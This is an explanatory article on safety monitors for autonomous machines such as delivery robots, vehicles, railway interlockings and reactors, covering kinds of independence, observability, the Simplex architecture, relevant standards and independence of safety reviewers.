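# Independence, observability and capability of safety monitors for autonomous systems

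## What a safety monitor is and which properties are in dispute

A safety monitor is a component that watches an autonomous system and steps in when the system is about to do harm. The system may be a robot, a road vehicle, an aircraft or a software agent, and it is autonomous because it chooses its own actions without an operator directing each one. The monitor does none of the system's own work, such as planning routes or carrying parcels, so its designers can keep it small. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French research laboratory LAAS, defines a monitor as responsible only for safety. It checks whether certain properties hold and triggers corrective action when they do not.

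Engineers disagree about how much a monitor should share with the system it watches. One fault can disable both if they share sensors or computers, but a monitor that shares nothing with the system usually observes less.

### The parts of a monitored system

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. A neural network steers it using images from a forward-facing camera. The network, camera and motors together form the supervised system, meaning the autonomous system, or its main controller, whose behaviour the monitor checks. The monitor is a small separate computer with its own battery, a wheel sensor for speed and a laser scanner. The scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the ground and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The monitor can only brake. A spring applies the brake unless a current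 from the monitor holds it off, so the robot stops if the monitor loses power.

The monitor's observations are the scanner's distance readings and the wheel speed. Its rules, mostly if-then statements, connect these observations to actions, such as braking if the robot is moving and something is too close. An intervention is any action the monitor can take, such as braking, blocking a command, or handing over to a fallback controller. A fallback controller is a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the main one, as in the Simplex architecture.

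The monitor needs a numerical threshold for "too close". Masson sorts the states that a monitor can distinguish by how close they are to catastrophe. In catastrophic states, the harm has happened and the designer assumes it is irreversible. Warning states surround these, so every path to catastrophe must pass through one, and the monitor acts there. The width of this warning region comes from a worst-case calculation based on the machine's physics and the monitor's delay. Suppose the robot's monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and react, and the brake slows the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. At full speed, the robot travels 0.3 metres before braking starts and 0.75 metres while braking, so any threshold under 1.05 metres is too short, even for a stationary obstacle.

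After the intervention, the system should end in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For the delivery robot, that mostly means standing still. But a robot at rest on a level crossing is not safe, and stopping can also prolong an injury. Masson cites Malm and colleagues (2010), who found that in most accidents between people and robots, the person is crushed against an object. A robot that shuts down at that point keeps the person pinned. An aircraft in flight has no state of rest to fall back on.

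### Reactors, refineries and robots

The idea of a safety monitor is older than autonomous robots. A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and power, and shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a set limit. In a pressurised-water reactor, it cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods, and the rods drop into the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers in its rules to criteria for such systems that the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, first proposed in 1968. Concern that a single cause could defeat several protective parts together dates to early 1969, according to NRC staff.

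Chemical plants and refineries use a closely related system, the safety instrumented system. For example, when sensors detect that a temperature has passed its limit, a logic unit triggers a valve that stops the flow of heating fluid. These parts are used only for safety and are separate from the equipment that runs the process. An international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, appeared in 2003.

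Preckshot's 1994 *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* describes a reactor's controls as successive lines of defence. The control system keeps the reactor in its normal range. If it fails, the trip system shuts the reactor down, and if that also fails, emergency cooling protects the fuel. All of these lines depend on sensors, and Preckshot considered it a serious safety concern if one sensor failure could disable more than one of them. The delivery robot's designers face the same concern when they decide which systems may read the camera.

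Autonomy gives engineers another reason to use a monitor, because they can seldom verify the main controller. Masson gives three reasons for this difficulty: a full model of the system is usually missing or hard to build, the number of scenarios is infinite, and the software is non-deterministic, so it may behave differently when the same situation recurs. A neural network that steers by camera is especially hard to verify because nobody can list all the images it will encounter. With a monitor, engineers can apply their strongest proofs to a component simple enough to verify and rely on it to catch the controller's errors.

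The comparison with reactors is limited. *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2016), the standard guide to reactor instrumentation, recommends measuring plant conditions directly, as far as practicable, instead of inferring them. A gauge can measure excess pressure, which is close to being the hazard itself. No instrument can directly measure whether a pedestrian is about to be hurt, so the monitor on a pavement has to infer it, and much of the dispute comes from what that inference requires.

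### Five senses of independence

Writers on monitors use the word "independent" in at least five senses, and it is easy to prove one and claim another.

Architectural independence means that the monitor shares no sensor, processor, power supply, data or actuator path with the supervised system. In a power plant, engineers achieve this through distance, barriers and electrical isolation, but the IAEA acknowledges that complete physical separation may be impractical where sensors or actuators are close together, as they are at the control rod drives. The delivery robot's monitor has its own scanner, computer, battery and brake, so it meets the definition, although it shares the robot's chassis.

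Independence in development means that different people build the monitor and the supervised system, from different designs, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Nuclear engineers call this diversity. The two systems can differ in the quantity they measure, the hardware technology, the algorithm or the team. The IAEA warns against assuming that products from different manufacturers are diverse, because the manufacturers may use the same processor or license the same operating system.

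Organisational independence concerns who can put pressure on whom. The IAEA advises that the people who check a safety system should set their own scope, keep the budget and time they need to finish their review, and report to management without adverse pressure from the developers. At the robot company, the manager responsible for punctual deliveries would not be able to shorten the braking threshold.

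Non-interference means that the supervised system cannot alter, delay or switch off the monitor. It does not require separate hardware. If two programs share a processor but the hardware prevents each from writing to the other's memory, neither can tamper with the other, although a power cut would stop both. Where separate machines must exchange data, the IAEA mentions one-way links with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

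Failure independence is a statistical property: that one component fails on a given occasion does not make it likelier that the other fails too. Write S for the event that the supervised system overlooks an obstacle and M for the event that the monitor misses it. Failure independence then means

P(M | S) = P(M), and therefore P(S and M) = P(S) × P(M).

Suppose the robot's neural network and its monitor each miss one obstacle in 1,000 overall. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. But if the obstacles the network misses also tend to be hard for the scanner to detect, the monitor might miss a tenth of them. Both then fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often, even though each component's own failure rate is unchanged.

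Engineers can use separation, diverse development, organisational distance and non-interference, but these measures don't guarantee that failures will be independent. Only a record of failures can show whether they are. Common-cause failure, in which several components fail from a single cause such as a shared sensor or design error, defeats this independence. The causes that the IAEA lists include fire, flood and errors in maintenance, software tools and the specification. A hazard missing from the specification affects both teams' work, even if the teams are separate. Preckshot cited data, which he called "very sparse", that suggest different programmers working to the same requirements too often make similar mistakes.

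Safety analysts like to multiply the failure probabilities of systems because the product is so small. An IAEA guide tells them not to unless the systems are diverse and meet a long list of conditions on isolation, separation and resistance to earthquakes and other hazards. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the product is correct. The guide accepts that designers cannot eliminate every vulnerability to common-cause failure.

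### Observability and capability

Observability is how far one can work out the facts that matter for safety from the signals the monitor receives. (Control theorists use the word more narrowly, for whether the outputs of a mathematical model determine its internal state.) If a dangerous situation and a harmless one produce identical signals, no rule can make the monitor brake in one and not in the other. For example, a scanner that points horizontally detects nothing ahead whether it faces a staircase leading down or an open pavement. Masson recounts how a Knightscope patrol robot fell down a flight of stairs in Washington in 2017 and landed in a fountain. The year before, a robot of the same model had driven into a toddler in a Californian shopping centre; the child had fallen to the ground, and the robot did not detect him.

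Monitoring capability is broader than observability and includes what the monitor can detect, how early, and what it can then do about it. The usual measure is coverage, the share of hazardous situations that the monitor detects and averts when they arise. Good observability does not guarantee good coverage. If the scanner first detects a child at half a metre, the child is perfectly observable, but a robot that needs 1.05 metres to stop cannot stop in time.

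A coverage figure also depends on which hazards its author counted. Masson analysed a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of airport runway lamps. The analysis examined 1,623 possible deviations from the planned missions and identified ten highly critical hazards. The monitor could address four of them: excessive speed, losing track of the robot's position, entering a forbidden zone, and collision. Operating rules had to deal with others, including a flat battery and a runway still open to aircraft. Even a monitor that covered its four hazards completely would have left the other six to other means.

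A monitor that never releases the brake has high coverage, because it prevents every collision the robot could cause, but it also keeps the robot from working. Two further terms describe such drawbacks. A false alarm is an alert or intervention when no hazard was present. False alarms reduce production, and the IAEA notes that operators also gradually lose confidence in the equipment and may later disregard valid signals. Permissiveness is the degree to which the monitor leaves the system free to do its useful work. Even a justified stop can reduce permissiveness if the robot cannot resume work afterwards.

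LAAS has built a tool that derives monitor rules automatically and uses a precise definition of permissiveness. The strict version requires every non-catastrophic state to remain reachable from every other one, which is written in temporal logic as AG(EF s) for each such state s. The weaker version, EF s, requires only that each of these states be reachable from the starting state. Masson points out that this weaker version allows interventions that can't be undone, such as an emergency stop after which the robot never moves again.

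### Giving the monitor the camera

The delivery robot's scanner cannot detect the colour of a pedestrian light. It also misses stairs, the raised tail-lift of a lorry above its scanning plane, and often glass. The robot already carries a camera that could reveal most of this, and the designers could use it in several ways.

| What the monitor reads | What it gains | What it has in common with the supervised system |
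|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner only | Distances in one plane | No component; both still face the same weather |
| Scanner and the robot's camera, with its own image software | Colours, stairs, overhanging objects | Lens, camera and cable: dirt on the lens affects both |
| Scanner and the neural network's list of detected objects | Labelled objects at little computing cost | The camera and the network's errors: a pedestrian the network overlooks is not on the list |
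| Scanner and a second camera of its own | Much the same as with the robot's camera | No component, but low sun can dazzle both cameras |

With the second camera, the monitor keeps its architectural independence but loses some failure independence, so the two properties need separate names. A monitor that shares the robot's own camera loses both. Woodman and colleagues (2012) built a robot monitor of this general kind, which filters commands to the motors and can stop the robot. It uses the same view of the system's state as the controller, so Masson notes that it may have the same errors. However, it also intervenes when it detects strong uncertainty in the observations.

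Nuclear practice has a rule for signals that control and protection systems share. The IAEA calls for the shared signal equipment to be classified as part of the protection system, for other systems to receive the signal only through isolating devices, and for the protection system to meet its requirements even when the shared equipment fails. Applied to the robot, this rule would make the camera part of the monitor, give the neural network a copy of the images, and require the scanner to suffice whenever the camera stops working. The rule handles the loss of the camera image well, but a clear, plausible and wrong image is harder to handle because there is no obvious sign that the monitor should stop using it.

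There are three positions on what a monitor should be able to observe. Advocates of full separation would reserve the camera for the neural network and accept that the monitor sees less. Others would give the monitor access to the system's internals, including the camera and the network's intermediate results, because it cannot prevent a hazard it cannot detect. A third group wants the robot to cooperate with the monitor by announcing its next manoeuvre, or reporting its own uncertainty, in a form the monitor can check.

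The dispute is over three questions. The first is whether separate monitors in fact fail independently. If they do not, separation loses more in observability than it gains in independence. The second is what a monitor can never detect from its observations, whatever its rules. The more it cannot detect, the stronger the case for giving it access to the system or having the system cooperate with it. The third is whether the monitor can act in time without stopping the system needlessly.

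## The case for a monitor that shares nothing with the system it supervises

Full separation is the oldest of the three positions, and safety standards for plants and vehicles tend to favour it. Its advocates' main argument is about how errors spread.

In a car with an electronic throttle, a processor computes the throttle angle from the position of the accelerator pedal. If its program hangs with the throttle open, any monitoring routine inside that program hangs too. Engineers therefore add a second processor, which reads the pedals itself, checks whether their positions justify the commanded angle, and can reset the main processor over a dedicated wire. The reset does not depend on the main processor, because a faulty program may fail to shut itself down. Masson gives the same reason for separating a robot's monitor from its control channel, and describes a design by Kane and Koopman (2013)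 in which the vehicle's own controller first attempts a soft stop. If the vehicle does not reach a safe state, a more reliable hard stop follows. A failed controller cannot perform the soft stop, so the hard stop must work without the controller.

A separate monitor can also be small enough to verify. Masson cites Täubig and colleagues (2012), who used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that an algorithm for avoiding static obstacles was correct. The proof helped them obtain certification at safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second strictest of four levels. Even a small component takes work to verify, though, and this proof did not cover moving obstacles.

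Separation also keeps such a proof valid for longer. If the monitoring code sits inside the controller, every update to the controller may change the monitor's timing, and Masson notes that such changes can invalidate an earlier certification. With a separate monitor, the company that runs the delivery robot could retrain the robot's neural network every week without changing the monitor.

Finally, a separate monitor can act as the last barrier when all other protection has failed. A software bug, a hack or poor training data can each send a robot too close to a pedestrian, and one rule about distance covers all three because it doesn't depend on the cause. The rule also covers causes that nobody has thought of, as long as the danger appears in the monitor's own readings.

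### The safety bag of a railway interlocking

The best-known early example comes from Austrian railways. In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra, an electronic interlocking, which is equipment that stops signallers from setting routes that would bring trains into conflict. Klein (1991) described the part of Elektra he called the safety bag.

When a signaller requests a route from a platform to the main line, Elektra's main channel works out which points to move and which signal to clear. Before the command reaches the track, the safety bag compares it with a list of rules. These might forbid moving points beneath a train or clearing a signal for a route into an occupied section. If the command breaks no rule, the equipment carries it out. Otherwise nothing moves and the signals stay at red. The safety bag cannot plan a route, and it does not check whether the main channel chose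 a sensible one.

The prototype was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules to a set of facts, and it needed only 100 to 200 rules. Signalling engineers had worked out what makes a route dangerous long before computers. Unlike on a pavement, the relevant facts fit in a short list: where the points lie, which sections are occupied and what the signals show.

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, explain that Elektra uses two channels of different design to guard against software mistakes and triplicated hardware to guard against breakdowns. The system can carry on when one of three computers fails, but triplication would not help with a design mistake, because all three copies of the program would contain it. The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. This shows that railways could build and run such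 a system, but not how often the safety bag caught a dangerous command or how often both channels were wrong together.

Elektra also had an easier task than a robot's monitor because a railway has a good safe state. A train can wait at a red signal with no harm beyond the delay. Even an interlocking's channels have something in common, since both need to know where the trains are. If they rely on the same track detectors, a detector that reports an occupied section as empty gives both channels the same wrong information.

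### Independent monitors on robots

Roboticists took up the idea of an independent monitor under several names, including safety manager, guardian agent and emergency layer. The LAAS laboratory in Toulouse has developed it most systematically. Its paper *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* assumes that software as complex as an autonomous system's can hardly be free of faults. It proposes a separate safety channel that observes part of the system's state and triggers its own safety actions.

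A monitor that shares nothing with the controller has its own sensors, its own computer and its own way to intervene. It is therefore unaffected by faults in the controller's perception, keeps running if the controller crashes, and can brake without the controller relaying the command. A monitor that lacks any one of the three still depends on the controller. For example, a monitor with a separate computer and scanner is of little use if it can stop the robot only by sending the controller a message.

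The LAAS monitors mostly compare sensor values with fixed thresholds, using rules derived with a tool called SMOF. Masson contrasts them with a design by Feth and colleagues (2017), in which the supervisor models its surroundings, predicts how the situation will develop and estimates the risk. That supervisor can anticipate danger earlier and choose subtler responses. Masson still considers the simpler analysis more consistent with a monitor's role as a last barrier. This makes sense, because predicting what pedestrians will do makes a supervisor complex enough to start needing supervision itself.

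Tomatis and colleagues (2003) used an independent monitor on a robot that guided visitors in public for five months. The monitor ran on its own hardware component. According to Masson, it had few means of observation or intervention, but no fault in the main software could affect it. The deployment was a success, but the robot also had other safety mechanisms, so the success cannot be attributed to the monitor alone.

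Other designs put the monitor on a separate computer but connect it more closely to the rest of the robot. Casimiro and colleagues (2014) proposed a "safety kernel" on a dedicated circuit board. If a distance sensor becomes defective, the kernel increases the distance the vehicle must keep from obstacles. The vehicle can keep working with a poor sensor, provided the kernel detects the problem.

Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, also separate safety from control, but only in software. They write the rules for their Safety Protection System during hazard analysis. Engineers first use these rules to check that the design meets every safety constraint, and the system later uses them to block unsafe operations while the robot runs. The researchers tested the system on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot that carried objects around a room, by injecting faults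 into the controller and the sensors. The system consistently identified and handled the controller faults.

These results are what one would expect from a monitor that shares the controller's view of the robot's state. If a faulty controller commands too high a speed, the shared view is still correct and the monitor can block the command. But if the shared view places a person two metres to the left of where she stands, a command that endangers her can appear safe to both the controller and the monitor. The monitor's response to uncertain observations helps when a faulty sensor's readings are noisy, but not when they are precise and wrong. Advocates of separation would give the monitor a second set of observations to handle this case.

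### The Simplex architecture

A safety bag can only reject commands, which is enough on a railway, where red signals keep everyone safe. An aircraft needs another controller to fly it after the monitor has rejected the main one. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the United States in the 1990s, provides this second controller.

The main controller performs the system's task and can be as complicated as its designers like. The verified fallback usually performs less well. A decision module chooses which one commands the motors, and it must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still bring the system back to safety.

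Write x for the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and S for the set of states in which no harm has occurred. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the system reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The recovery region R contains every state from which the fallback keeps the system out of harm from then on:

R = {x in S : φ(t, x) is in S for every t ≥ 0}.

R is smaller than S. A delivery robot moving at full speed towards a wall 10 centimetres away has harmed nobody, but its brake can no longer prevent the collision. That state is in S but not in R. Engineers work out R before the system goes into service.

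The decision module then repeats one test at short intervals. Let δ be the time from one test until the result of the next test takes effect. Let Reach(x, δ) be the set of all states that the system could pass through during that time, under any command that the main controller could issue. The switching condition is:

- if Reach(x, δ) lies entirely within R, the main controller may command the motors;
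- otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The test covers every possible command because the main controller might issue any of them. Suppose the system starts in R with the fallback in command. Each time the test succeeds, the system stays in R at least until the result of the next test takes effect. When a test fails, the fallback therefore takes over in a state from which it can recover, so the system never leaves S, whatever the main controller does.

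For the delivery robot, the state consists of its speed v and its distance d from a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is the brake, which slows the robot by a = 1.5 metres per second every second. The robot needs v²/2a metres to stop, so R contains the states in which d is at least that large. Suppose δ is 0.2 seconds and the neural network can make the robot gain b = 1 metre per second every second. Below top speed, the decision module must brake when

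d < vδ + ½bδ² + (v + bδ)²/2a.

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the brake acts, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. At 0.5 metres per second, the threshold is about 28 centimetres. A calculation that assumed constant speed would give only 18 centimetres, and the robot could hit the obstacle if the network accelerated before the brake acted. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot cannot accelerate further, so the threshold is the 1.05 metres calculated earlier.

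The proof assumes that the decision module receives the true state. If the scanner reports two metres when the true distance is one, the module applies a correct rule to the wrong distance. Simplex protects against errors in the main controller, but its definition does not require separate sensors. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, write that the safety contribution of a Simplex-style arrangement depends on what the monitor covers, how quickly the switch happens, what the fallback can do, and whether the parts are independent. The proof assumes both adequate coverage and independence.

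It also assumes that engineers can work out R in advance. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this a closed-world assumption and relaxes it for cars, because other drivers do things no designer foresaw. In its architecture, a nominal channel drives the car, and a simpler supervisor channel takes over if the nominal channel fails. One part of the supervisor looks for critical errors and switches control, and another brings the car to a safe stop. The car may have to steer to the side of the road first, because stopping in the left lane of a motorway, or in a tunnel, creates a new danger.

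Törngren and colleagues considered using a second copy of the main driving system instead, but found three problems. Engineers would still not know how to show that either copy was safe. A common cause could disable both. And if the two were different and disagreed, something would have to decide between them. Their supervisor therefore uses simpler algorithms, based on models whose behaviour engineers can trace, though it still steers and brakes through the same vehicle as the main system.

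The architecture is still in use for much newer systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and drones that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose neural networks behind today's chatbots. In their proposal, planning and monitoring both work from one symbolic model of the world, which lists objects and how they relate to each other. They acknowledge that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into this model. A designer can thus adopt Simplex and still end up close to Woodman's position, with a monitor that inherits the main system's mistakes about its surroundings. (Synergistic Simplex, a variant in which the two sides help each other, belongs with the case for cooperation.)

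### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets designers share equipment between safety functions and ordinary ones. But it requires them to treat all the shared hardware and software as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. A company that ran the delivery robot's neural network on the monitor's processor would have to develop the network to the monitor's standard or prove that the network could not disturb the monitor.

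The standard's first edition listed the safety bag among its recommended techniques, and the current edition refers to diverse monitors. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a consultancy's summary, describes one that runs on the same computer as the main controller. The monitor has its own specification, programming language, software tools and protected area of the computer. Like the safety bag, it keeps the system out of unsafe states and does not try to prove that the controller is correct. But it is much less than fully separate from the controller, because the two share a computer.

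IEC 61511 applies the general standard to chemical plants and refineries, where it calls for the safety instrumented system to be separate from the control system to the extent that the control system cannot compromise it. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, gives five reasons for this:

- fewer failures that affect both systems;
- freedom to change, maintain, test and document the control system;
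- easier validation of the safety system;
- better security, because changes to the control system's functions or data do not affect the safety system;
- less analysis to show that both systems are properly designed.

Only the first reason depends on how the two systems fail. The other four would hold even if separate systems fail together more often than engineers expect, and they are probably why many plant operators separate the systems. On the first reason, the association says only that separate components are likely to come from different vendors and design teams, which gives "some assurance" about common causes. The IAEA's warning about manufacturers that buy the same processor also applies to these components.

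ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures. In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes another to fail, as when one program overwrites another program's memory. "Freedom from interference" means that no cascading failure can lead to the violation of a safety requirement, which is close to what this reference calls non-interference. Independence also rules out common-cause failures, so two programs on one processor can have freedom from interference without being independent.

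Engineers show independence through a dependent-failure analysis. They list everything that could connect the failures of two components, then either remove each connection or explain why it is harmless. They argue from mechanisms and do not measure how independent the failures are.

In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes a practice for run-time assurance that follows the same pattern as Simplex. A complex function, such as a learned autopilot, flies the aircraft inside safe boundaries. A safety monitor watches those boundaries, and a switch hands control to a recovery function before the aircraft crosses them. Only the monitor, switch and recovery function have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, which appeals to manufacturers who could never certify the complex function by the usual route.

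*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) addresses the matter through the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The University of York issued version 1.1 in July 2026. The guidance assumes that developers already have a conventional safety process, and it expects that process to include a search for common-cause failures at every level of the design, from the whole system down to its components. Whatever the engineers find must appear in the safety requirements. So a company could not settle the question by showing the monitor and the system as separate in the initial design, because a shared component may enter the design much later.

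### What independence earns under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lets designers split a safety requirement between two components and develop one or both to a lower safety level, provided that the components are independent and each could meet the requirement alone. The standard grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D for the gravest risks. Below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough. A requirement at level D can be split into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM.

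Suppose the robot company builds a driverless van. One safety goal is that no fault in the electronics may make the van drive into a person ahead. The company rates this goal ASIL D because the injury could be fatal, the situation is common and nobody is on board to take over. Without a monitor, the steering network and everything it relies on must meet ASIL D, and engineers have no accepted way to achieve that for a large neural network.

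The company therefore adds a monitor with its own laser scanner and its own path to the brakes, and splits the requirement:

1. The monitor must brake before the van reaches an obstacle. This requirement keeps level D, written D(D); the letter in brackets records the level of the original goal.
2. The network must plan a path that avoids obstacles. This becomes QM(D).
3. A dependent-failure analysis must show that no single fault can defeat both.

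The network now needs no ASIL for this goal. For ASIL D software, the standard highly recommends tests that show how each condition in a decision affects the outcome. These tests make sense for the monitor's few hundred lines of code but make little sense for a network with millions of learned weights. Törngren and colleagues also note that the nominal channel can have a lower ASIL if the monitor is responsible for detecting violations.

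The split depends on the third step. If the analysis reveals that the monitor takes its distance readings from the network's camera, the split fails and the network must again be developed to level D. The company could also have chosen B plus B, but it would then have had to develop the neural network to level B. The split relaxes only the rules for how engineers develop each part. The van as a whole must still meet the level D limit on random hardware failures, which is about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

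The permitted splits look like sums. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, then 3 + 1, 2 + 2 and 4 + 0 all equal 4. This addition would be valid if each level reduced risk by the same factor and the components failed independently, because adding levels would then be equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The standard requires an analysis to support the claim of independence, but not failure records that confirm it. Spotorno and colleagues warn that a modular design does not by itself establish sufficient independence or justify a decomposition.

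Another gap is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that works exactly as designed but overlooks a pedestrian in low sun has not malfunctioned. Törngren and colleagues list such performance limits as a source of danger separate from hardware faults, design faults and the behaviour of other road users. The company cannot claim the decomposition as protection against these limits, which may well be the larger problem for a camera-driven van.

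### What the two systems still share

No monitor shares literally nothing with the system it supervises. Designers can use the following checklist to find what remains.

| Shared resource | How one fault can reach both sides | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply and earth connection | A voltage surge enters both computers | Does each circuit lead back to its own battery, including the return wire? |
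| Clock or time signal | A wrong time makes old readings look fresh | Does the monitor keep its own time? |
| Sensor mounting | A knock tilts the bracket that holds both sensors | Would the monitor notice that its own sensor had moved? |
| Weather and light | Fog or glare weakens different sensors together | In which conditions do both sensors perform badly? |
| Maps and calibration files | An error in the map moves a forbidden zone for both | Who made each copy, and from what? |
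| Processed data, such as a list of detected objects | An object missing from the list escapes both | Can the monitor act on raw readings alone? |
| Brakes, steering and chassis | Worn brakes defeat the controller and the monitor | What must still work for the monitor's stop to succeed? |
| Housing and cooling | Water or heat damages both computers | How far apart are they? |
| Compiler, operating system and libraries | A flaw in a tool produces the same error in both programs | Do the two teams use the same tools? |
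| Hazard analysis and specification | A hazard that the analysts missed is in neither design | Has anyone outside the project looked for missing hazards? |
| Maintenance and software updates | One technician or server installs a bad file on both | Can a single account change both systems? |
| Management | One manager under pressure relaxes both | Who can change the monitor's thresholds? |

Even the delivery robot's monitor shares a chassis, the weather, a hazard analysis and probably a technician with the neural network. Duplicating equipment would not address the shared weather or hazard analysis, which require different kinds of sensor and different people, respectively.

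In their safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask engineers to write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety case might not hold. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, while others only give grounds to doubt it. Engineers can treat each row of the checklist as a reason to doubt that the monitor is independent, then either answer the doubt with evidence or weaken the claim. This won't reveal a shared resource that nobody thought of, but it prevents a known one from being left out of the argument.

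### Independence of the people who check

Researchers have studied the last row of the checklist less than the others. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, a section of his 2025 book on robotaxis, argues that technical safeguards are not enough because the people who approve a system respond to incentives. He imagines an assessor who must judge whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. Even an honest assessor may sign, because the assessor works for the head of engineering, who will receive a large bonus if the launch is on time and will dismiss anyone who refuses.

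ISO 26262 has four levels of independence for such reviews. The two lowest, I0 and I1, call for a different person from the one who did the work. At I2, the reviewer must come from outside the team, and at I3 from outside the department. Koopman considers this a start, but objects that organisational separation doesn't guarantee competence or freedom from pressure. A reviewer in another department may hold stock options worth several million dollars that become worthless if the launch fails. Specialists in conventional safety may also approve a machine-learning system because they don't know enough about machine learning to find its faults.

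His own definition therefore requires reviewers to be technically competent and to have no substantive incentive to reach a particular conclusion. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, turns much of this into requirements. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They cannot have worked on the design, and they need a separate chain of management. For life-critical systems, an outside body must accredit their independence. A consultancy can thus help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but the same team cannot do both.

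Koopman also considers negative assessments, which protect very little if executives can overrule them. If the company's backers insist on a positive assessment before any launch, pressure to meet the launch date becomes pressure to pass the assessment. Managers might then try to influence the assessor. Koopman accepts that any incentive system can go wrong, but he prefers this one to one based on a deadline.

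He argues from incentives and a deliberately extreme example, and doesn't compare accident rates between companies with and without independent review. But his argument addresses a gap in the case for separation. The proof for the Simplex architecture holds only for the recovery region the engineers calculated. Someone can defeat the monitor without touching its scanner, battery or brake by shortening the robot's braking threshold from 1.05 metres to 0.8 so that it stops less often on busy pavements.

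### What the view concedes

Advocates of separation accept that their monitor is weak. Masson writes that a monitor integrated into the control channel has more powerful means of detection and recovery, while an independent one has fewer of both but can still act when the others have failed.

The limits on intervention matter as much as the limits on observation but get less attention. A monitor's main intervention is usually to shut the robot down, and any more complex intervention adds to what engineers must verify. Masson describes a helicopter emergency system by Arora and colleagues (2015) that stores escape routes computed in advance. The monitor only has to select one, so engineers don't need to certify the full route planner, but they must still certify whatever flies the chosen route. A separate monitor is justified by being small and provable, and each new intervention makes it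 less so.

Designers who accept this view can still use better-informed monitors. A robot can have monitors inside its planning and control software, with full access to the camera and the network, and a separate monitor behind them that depends on none of these. The internal monitors deal with most problems early and gently, and the separate one brakes the robot if they fail. This version of the position is easier to defend because it requires only the last barrier to be separate.

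However, layers do not help with a hazard that only the internal monitors can detect, such as a staircase leading down in the delivery robot's path. If the network and the internal monitors all misread the image, the last barrier will not react. The company can restrict the robot's routes to avoid stairs, but Törngren and colleagues note that such restrictions reduce the risk only up to a point, beyond which the vehicle is no longer much use. A company that insists on full separation has to keep the robot off any street with a hazard its scanner misses.

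## The case for a monitor with access to the system's internals

Engineers who favour giving the monitor access to the system's internals point to hazards that a separate scanner misses, such as a staircase leading down or a lorry's raised tail-lift. The robot's camera captures both. Even when the neural network misinterprets the image, the system may contain signs of the mistake, such as a disagreement between two modules or unusual values in the network's middle layers.

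A separate monitor can detect other faults, but only late. Suppose the delivery robot's image software slows from ten results a second to one every two seconds. On an empty pavement, the robot's speed and distances stay normal and it breaks no rule, but it now travels three metres between results. The separate monitor can react only once something comes within 1.05 metres and crosses the scanning plane. A monitor that reads the time stamps on the results could detect the delay in a fraction of a second and slow the robot before anyone is near it.

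*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), makes a related argument about emergency braking. A car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser can't distinguish the two, so a monitor that reads only the laser would have to stop the car for everything. A monitor that reads raw camera pixels has the same problem, because no simple rule connects pixels to a pedestrian. The survey therefore recommends monitoring the learned function that locates pedestrians.

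The same problem arises for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) added fog, blur and noise to landing images. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a monitor that checked only those would have detected nothing wrong.

### Listening on the communication bus

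The least intrusive form of access is listening to the messages the system's computers already exchange. In most cars these travel over a CAN bus, a shared cable on which every unit can receive every message. A monitor can connect to the cable and receive messages without sending any.

In *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle (ARV)*, Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2015) monitored the vehicle through its network traffic because developers increasingly buy components as black boxes and cannot insert monitoring code into them. Their monitor turns the traffic into true-or-false statements about the vehicle and checks them against safety requirements. When run on logs from vehicle tests, it found violations of several requirements. The traffic therefore carried enough information to reveal these violations, but the logs do not show whether the monitor could have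 prevented harm.

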